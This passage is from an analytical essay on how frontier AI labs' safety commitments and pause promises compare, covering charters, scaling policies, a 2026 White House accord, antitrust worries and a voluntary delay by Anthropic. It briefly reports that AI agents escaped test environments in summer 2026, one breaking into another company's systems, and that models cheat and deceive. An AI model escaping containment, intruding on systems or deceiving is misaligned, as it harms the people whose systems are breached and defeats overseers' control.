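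No team in the six earlier races made a promise like OpenAI's to stop competing and help a rival. If OpenAI kept it, the race would have one fewer team when haste was most dangerous. However, OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and close to building AGI, and the charter gives outsiders no way to challenge that decision. The clause applies only if the rival is ahead, so a tie would not trigger it. OpenAI would also have to explain to its investors why it was helping a competitor.

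OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as one way the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles without the promise, and Euronews reported that the company would no longer step aside. But on 24 June the charter was still on OpenAI's website and still contained the clause. OpenAI has not announced ever invoking the clause, and it is now unclear whether the company considers itself bound by it.

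### The Seoul commitments and Google DeepMind

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and one Chinese firm, Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework and to define the point at which a severe risk from its models would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that point.

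This promise makes no exception for a careless rival, so as written it is stricter than most of what the same companies wrote later. But each company sets its own thresholds and, like He Jiankui, judges its own compliance.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection. The company tests its models for early signs that they are approaching one of these levels, then prepares a response for internal councils to review. In the February 2025 version, Google described its measures as recommendations for the industry. It argued that they would protect society only if all relevant companies provided similar protection, and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same.

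### If a rival is careless

In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it tests models for severe risks and protects against them. OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would do so only if it first confirmed that the risks had really changed, announced the adjustment publicly, judged that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

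Critics singled out this clause. Fortune (2025) sought comment from Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI. One defense of the clause is that a second dangerous system adds less risk once the first is on the market. But the last condition ties OpenAI's minimum standard to that of the least careful company in the race. If several companies adopted the same clause, each could loosen its rules a little in response to the others.

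The public announcement is the most useful of the conditions, because outsiders would at least learn that OpenAI had lowered its standard. The company does not appear to have made one. Its newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly for European law, keeps the Preparedness Framework in use.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic originally promised more, and its promise did not depend on what anyone else did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. If the safeguards were not ready, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the central sentence quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

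The old policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards as a precaution, because it could not tell whether its model had crossed the threshold that required them. These safeguards included programs that screen requests and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

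Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause unilaterally. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The quotation is from version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as the latest version on 2 December.

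The policy's main argument is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one company stopped to add safeguards and the others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen, but it wanted to change the promise before having to keep it.

In a post explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) gave three more reasons:

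- Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.
- Governments had moved slowly and had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
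- The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

The last reason is the strongest, because a company that promises to pause until it has a protection nobody can build has promised to stop indefinitely. Ambiguity is a weaker excuse, because Anthropic dealt with it in 2025 by assuming the worst and adding the safeguards.

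People outside the company disagreed about how much it had given up. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe the old policy as a commitment to pause. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy might change as they learned more, but never that it depended on other companies adopting a similar one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought the company had basically given up on hard commitments in favour of arguments that it found reasonable itself. He still thought it was better to retreat openly than to break the policy silently or change it just before a release.

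### The case the new policy leaves out

Anthropic kept three commitments that depend on its competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads, and no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
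| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires a delay when the race is close and at least one rival is careless. In the race models, danger is greatest in that situation, which is also the one Anthropic had in mind when it dropped its earlier promise. OpenAI's framework imposes a restriction that the company may loosen if a rival misbehaves. Anthropic's current commitments require it to pause only if it is safely ahead or its rivals behave well.

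Anthropic must also know what its rivals are doing. The first commitment requires "clear evidence" about their progress, and the second requires "strong evidence" about their safety. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Competitors could help by disclosing their precautions, but that might reveal how much progress they had made.

If the industry's models already pose a high risk and Anthropic wants to go ahead on the grounds that its own add little to that risk, it must publish a report analysing the competition. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve the report. In other cases, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide, and tell the board and the trust afterwards.

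An outside review of the risk report is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, but the trust can ask for one at any time. In February Anthropic said none of its models yet required such a review. At least 200 employees see the full report, and staff can report violations anonymously. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but does not judge whether the decisions were right.

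The next table compares the promises on the points that mattered most in the earlier races. The last column covers only what the companies have disclosed.

| Promise | Trigger | Who decides | Who outside can check | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | A safety-conscious rival is close to AGI first | OpenAI | Nobody | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Risk passes a company's own limit | Each company | Readers of its framework | No model abandoned |
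| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | A model reaches a critical capability level | Internal councils | Mostly readers of its reports | No pause |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal safety group | The public, once OpenAI announces a change | None |
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Anthropic leads clearly, or all its close rivals are careful | Chief executive and scaling officer | Reviewers in some cases; a yearly check of procedure | None |

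### Signs of haste

In April 2025, shortly before OpenAI revised its framework, news reports citing unnamed people familiar with the testing claimed that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions these reports. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well. The revised framework does give automated tests a larger role, because the company was updating its models more often, and supplements them with slower studies by experts. Automation can shorten a review without making it worse, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the time saved came from automation and how much from leaving things out.

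Late safety reports are easier to verify. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025 and published the first safety documentation about three weeks later. It explained that the first release was experimental, though people were already using the model during those three weeks. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and the company answered that it was keeping its public promises. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Both explanations depend on the company's own label for its model.

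Anthropic admitted smaller lapses in October 2024. It had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and some of the tests had left out basic methods for drawing out a model's full abilities. It thought neither lapse had made its models much riskier. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed work. A longer interval gives testers time to be thorough, but it also lets a model improve for longer between checks.

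Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that in July 2026 OpenAI agents left a test environment and broke into another company's systems, one of several escapes that summer by models from different developers. These incidents do not prove that anyone skipped a check to stay ahead, because poor containment can have causes other than hurry.

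### Nine hours in September

Pressure to slow down grew after the summer. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire public warning, and that Altman told OpenAI's staff the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals.

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. Within nine hours, Musk had written "Dario is right", Altman had agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called the direction correct. Musk's support was the most surprising, because he had not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman accepted the shift would have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile to keep people's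 confidence in American AI companies.

None of these statements specified a speed, a date or a penalty. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that otherwise the campaign was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. Amodei's own proposal was conditional. He thought democratic countries could slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over Chinese ones, or Chinese projects would overtake them.

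In the most concrete promise, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Altman called this a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei also wanted an exemption from American antitrust law so that the companies could coordinate. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety.

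On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. They agreed to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord created no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

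### Anthropic delays a release

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the general release of its latest model by six weeks and limited its use by employees. The company had found that its programs for detecting misuse were not yet good enough for a more capable model. It might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. It would also try waiting two weeks before using a new frontier model to train later ones.

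Anthropic held back a model on its own nine months after it had stopped promising to do so. The new policy allowed the delay but did not require it, as Anthropic had made clear in April by adding that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. The delay suggests that a company can be careful without a promise, but its rivals cannot plan around caution that it may drop at any time. The delay also covered release and use inside the company, whereas the 2023 promise had covered training.

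In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He prefers what he calls a race to the top, in which one company's good practices spread to others through competition for staff and customers. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

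Amodei admits that this works better for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad bargain because Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety. He thinks even Anthropic's own safety standard is woefully inadequate. Amodei's evidence comes from his own recruiting. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 is somewhat stronger evidence, although in 2025 OpenAI and Google both used those frameworks to allow for a response to careless competitors.

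Anthropic has since brought in evaluators from METR and SecureBio, two organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities, and from the consulting firm Accenture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), it also plans to publish in January 2027 a policy framework on the pace of research.

### Working with competitors

The companies have cooperated most easily when doing so did not slow them down. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research. Amazon and Meta joined later, and in 2025 the members agreed to warn one another about flaws in their models and attempts to attack them. Such warnings benefit every member without requiring any of them to hold back a product.

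In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results that August. Each relaxed some of its safeguards so that the other could test properly. Anthropic found two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, more likely than its own to help with harmful requests, while OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's models or better. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models often refused to answer factual questions when they were unsure. The exercise showed that direct competitors can inspect each other and publish unflattering results. But they tested only models that were already released, so neither company could have stopped a release or learned how far ahead the other was.

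In December 2026 the same two companies agreed to keep secret the mathematical weaknesses that each had separately found, while testing unreleased models, in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI had first told the American government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. On 2 December, before revealing their part in the discoveries, they joined Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in supporting the government's call for a faster move to newer encryption standards, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Conflicting warnings unsettled the markets that week, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) in *The world is not ending*.

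In their joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed the findings but withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They restricted access to the results and tightened security around their most capable models. They also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards. Both aim to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

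This is the clearest case so far of two leading AI companies accepting a common limit. Like the physicists' arrangement of 1940, it restricts publication but not research. The companies justified their testing by saying it gives defenders time to act, and cited cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from similar discoveries. Secrecy was also in their own interest, because both depend on the internet they would have endangered.

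Anthropic and OpenAI gave up some credit by withholding their work, since publishing a break of important cryptography would have made either company's researchers famous. Unlike the physicists of 1940, neither company has announced a plan to publish the withheld work later under its original dates. Without those dates, neither can show outsiders that it was first.

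## Which of these mechanisms could work between AI labs

Anthropic and OpenAI could keep their cryptographic findings secret without slowing their research. A limit on the research itself would be harder to agree on than most limits in the earlier races. The companies are competing for far more money than any biologist was, and their Chinese competitors answer to a rival government. A company can profit from a model without publishing or selling it. Models also do some of the research that produces the next models, so a small lead may grow into a large one. If something goes wrong, most of the people harmed will have had no part in the race.

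A few differences from earlier scientific races make coordination easier for AI labs. Only four companies lead, and someone at the top of each has publicly favoured a slower pace. Their work also needs buildings and machines that are hard to hide, whereas Edwards and Steptoe could do their IVF work in a cottage hospital.

### Chips, data centres and money

Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures nearly all the advanced ones, and the Dutch firm ASML supplies the machines that print their finest details. A government with power over any of these firms could largely decide who trains a frontier model, a kind of power the Medical Research Council never had over IVF.

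Governments have so far used this power to try to win the race. In 2022 the United States tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, and barred companies that took its chip subsidies from investing in new factories there for the most advanced chips. Stafford and colleagues write that China responded by investing heavily in its own production, and that a state-funded Chinese company was already making chips as advanced as the world's best that year. This probably overstates the company's progress, since TSMC was mass-producing a more advanced generation, but China is clearly trying to end its dependence on foreign chips.

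To restrain American labs as well, Washington would have to attach safety conditions to the chips they buy at home. Nvidia is unlikely to ask for this because, like Perkin-Elmer in the genome race, it sells more equipment when its customers are racing. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed when other executives endorsed a slower pace in September 2026. Huang still signed the White House accord later that month.

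Controlling chips would also be incomplete, because an inspector who counts them can tell who is able to train a large model, but not what a company does with a model it already has.

Investors control the other input, and they might punish a company that holds back. Anthropic has now listed its shares, and Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that they rose about 8 percent in early trading after the company announced its delays on 30 November. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors can easily forgive a delay of weeks from a company that reportedly sees a market of $30 trillion. They might react very differently to a promise to stop.

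### A gate before release, or before training

The FDA could make vaccine firms wait because a firm earned nothing from a vaccine it could not sell. An AI company, however, can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. A regulator that controlled only sales would not control this use, which matters most in the race. It would also not cover accidents during testing, like those of summer 2026, when AI agents escaped.

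The European Union has the strongest powers so far. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. But companies do not need a licence before release, so the Commission has to find a fault before it can act, whereas the FDA could wait for a firm to prove its case. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the escapes, possibly that month.

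Some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover such testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. But it also requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that may arise from a model's development, and that duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. If the lawyers are right, Europe can't regulate what companies do with a model before they sell it there. A company could also keep a model out of Europe and go on using it in California.

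American law has no comparable approval requirement, though California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Mascellino reports that Trump called the voluntary White House accord morally binding and that, according to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Amodei now wants a five-part federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Anthropic has adopted weaker versions of some parts and calls these versions experiments.

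| Rule that Amodei proposes | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|
| A risk assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use | Writes risk reports under its own policy |
| Tests by the government or licensed testers, with power to block releases and internal training | Lets outside evaluators check and report |
| Evaluators embedded in each company | Has begun working with them |
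| A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve later ones | Waits 14 days |
| Thresholds that block more capable models without matching gains in safety | Has delayed its next model by at least six weeks |

The power to block training would matter most, because it would let testers stop work that a lab never releases. But the testers would need a standard, and AI has none as simple as two months of follow-up. Anthropic found its own capability thresholds ambiguous. The waiting period is easier to check, since an evaluator can count days. But someone still has to decide which models are "significantly" more capable, and a company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

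### A share for the loser

In the race models, teams stop rushing if second place is worth as much as first. AI companies could move towards that by holding shares in one another, merging their riskiest research into a joint project, or guaranteeing everyone access to the winner's technology.

Shared ownership already exists in a small way, because Google has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. The two companies still compete, perhaps because a minority stake pays much less than winning would. A joint project would end the race between its members, but it would put a very powerful technology under one management and probably leave out China. A promise of guaranteed access would have to cover the models that companies keep for their own research. The winner would be tempted to break it, since by then it might not need the others.

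Money may also fail to address the reason some people race. Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years before resigning, defines racing in *Principles for the AGI Race* as doing something otherwise harmful because the world would be better off if you won than if someone else did. Owning part of a rival will not make a company that thinks this way stop racing. The company needs to believe that the rival would be nearly as careful as itself.

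In Stafford and colleagues' model, greater enmity between rivals either raises the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged. They point out that Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, while Russia might. On that reasoning, sharing the reward is more likely to work between two companies in San Francisco than between the United States and China.

Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, suggests changing what counts as winning. He told the Associated Press that people could judge AI companies as they judge airlines, by whether they are on time and have not crashed. Airlines compete on those terms, but passengers notice a crash, while the public can't tell when an AI company has skipped a check.

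### What a pause would have to cover

Besides holding back a release, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January at the earliest. It is also moving more than 100 technical employees from making models more powerful to other work, including alignment (getting models to behave as intended), according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay.

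This would become shared restraint only if OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI accepted a similar delay. A longer pause would also need Meta and the strongest Chinese developers to take part.

The labs would then have to believe one another. A large training run occupies a data centre for a long time, so purchases of chips and electricity give some clues that one is under way. But only a company's own records show whether its newest model is helping to design the next, so Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. They would work inside the company, much as bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff, and examine training as well as finished models. He concedes that verification would be a challenge in authoritarian countries.

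In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. It says the world does not yet have those tools. Its signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing the tools before the government gets involved.

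Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, but it is doubtful whether his proposals would provide that much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models separate runaway self-improvement from the point where humans lose control, and considers even this optimistic. Waiting 14 days at each generation would then gain 84 days. The wait that Amodei wants in law would gain 360 to 540 days by the same calculation.

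That would roughly meet the lower end of his goal, but it conflicts with his condition that democracies slow down by no more than their lead over China. Parekh reports his estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. Even the 60-day wait would use up the longest of those leads. So by his own condition, American companies could not safely take the time he hopes for unless China slowed down too or chip controls lengthened the lead.

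The calculation probably overstates both the gain and the cost. Researchers could keep working with older models during each wait, so progress would not stop completely. Chinese companies might also slow down if they depend on copying American advances. Saunders makes the general point that a competitor that stays close behind by copying the leader may not be able to overtake it.

Someone also has to decide when a pause ends. The legally required wait that Amodei proposes would have a fixed minimum, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. This would avoid the main weakness of the flu pause, which was that the researchers who had stopped work also decided when to resume. Anthropic still decides for itself when to end its delay, which could last beyond January.

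### When restraint looks like a cartel

Unlike the scientists who paused in 1974, AI companies have millions of customers, and competition law generally prohibits rivals from agreeing to give customers less than a competitive market would.

Six days after the leaders of the four big labs endorsed a slower pace, subscribers to their chatbots sued all four companies in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports the plaintiffs' argument that an agreement to slow down makes paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone. They also cite the employees' July statement as a sign that the coordination began earlier, though its signatories were asking the government to act. The executives' statements seem weak evidence of an illegal deal because they were so vague, which also made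 them a weak safety measure.

Amodei had expected a legal problem and wanted the government to mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of experts, most of whom opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that harm competition.

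Another expert, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case, doubted that the authorities may weigh safety against competition at all. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned competitive bidding and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court rejected this defence. An agreement between AI labs to slow down "for safety" would sound uncomfortably similar, although a narrow agreement on how to test models might survive a legal challenge.

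*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Companies do benefit from fewer antitrust lawsuits, whatever their motives. But the legal risk is real, since a lawsuit was filed within a week, and a review letter for one specific arrangement would give companies much less freedom than an exemption.

So competition law makes some of the historical mechanisms much easier to use than others. Each company can slow down on its own, and all of them can obey a law that applies to everyone, because obeying a law is not an agreement with competitors. An agreement between rivals to stop, like the one the biologists made, is the riskiest option.

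### Who could arrange terms

Ari Patrinos settled the genome race by getting two rivals to meet secretly at his house. Antitrust lawyers would suspect a conspiracy if the heads of competing AI companies met secretly, so a broker would probably need official backing.

The White House is the obvious candidate to coordinate the labs, but it is unreliable. Trump resisted the September calls for a slowdown, then hosted the signing of the accord later that month. Under the accord, the companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which at least gives them an official reason to talk. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, disclosed in mid-September that the company had already been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks.

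A standards body might attract less suspicion, and one of the Chamber's experts thought it could deal with safety under existing antitrust law. Government institutes have technical knowledge that a standards body might lack. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests some models before release, though it cannot block them.

Embedded evaluators could also act as brokers if the same organisation worked inside several companies. It could tell each company whether the others were keeping their promises without revealing how far along they were. Rivals need to know that promises are being kept to trust an agreement, but in most versions of the race models, knowing each other's progress can make a close race more dangerous. The evaluators would have to be discreet, and they would need protection from any company that disliked their findings.

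Between the United States and China, only governments could fill this role. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Reporting accidents doesn't slow anyone down, and by doing it the two governments would learn something about whether they can trust each other's reports.

### The argument over slowing down

People who think a coordinated slowdown is feasible can point to how much has changed. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from such weak models. Now the models cheat and deceive in ways that researchers can study, so extra time would be useful. Only a few companies would have to agree, and their leaders say they want to. The employees' statement suggests that many of their staff would support them. But it also implies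 that a slowdown is not feasible yet, because the employees are asking for tools that nobody has built.

Others think only binding law can work. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, and concludes that the industry should not police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. Max Tegmark said in February 2026, during a dispute between an AI company and the Department of War, that public safety "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy". His Future of Life Institute reports, on the page that carries *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017), that three-quarters of American adults want strong regulation of AI and prefer oversight like that for medicines. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go further and make the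 most advanced AI illegal, according to Berkowitz.

The FDA's power over vaccine firms supports this position. But legislation can be slow. Parliament took six years to act on the Warnock report, and Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. A law that let an agency update the detailed requirements would adapt faster, but the agency could also weaken them under political pressure, as the White House tried to make the FDA do.

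The main argument against slowing down is that careful companies would lose the lead to careless ones. Elon Musk said in 2017, "If your competitor is racing toward AI and you don't, they will crush you." Amodei and David Sacks, who disagree about much else, both apply this argument to China. A company that stops may also lose its influence over everyone else's standards. There is some historical support for these concerns. When leading laboratories refused to make gene-edited babies, they left the first attempt to He Jiankui.

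This argument is much stronger against a long halt than against a short delay, since a company several months ahead can wait six weeks and still be ahead. Häggström rejects it even for a long halt, arguing that anyone on course to destroy the world should stop whatever others do. He supports a proposal called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), which Scott Alexander has argued against and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have defended. Stopping might change what governments and other companies think is possible, an effect that a simple race model leaves out. If it didn't change their views, the company would have given up its position and delayed the field only briefly.

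Saunders questions whether companies know they are in the race they describe. He warns against racing "your own shadow", or hurrying because of a rival whose progress nobody has checked. He wants claims about China to rest on evidence such as actual data centre construction. This mistake is easy to make, as the structural biologists showed when they greatly overestimated their chance of being scooped. Believing in a race can also create one, because a company or government that assumes talks will fail won't try them, and its rival will then see it racing.

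Saunders accepts that public test results show a fairly close race between Western labs. He asks those who race to write down in advance what would make them stop, such as gaining a large lead or facing a less dangerous opponent. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he does not say what evidence would convince him.
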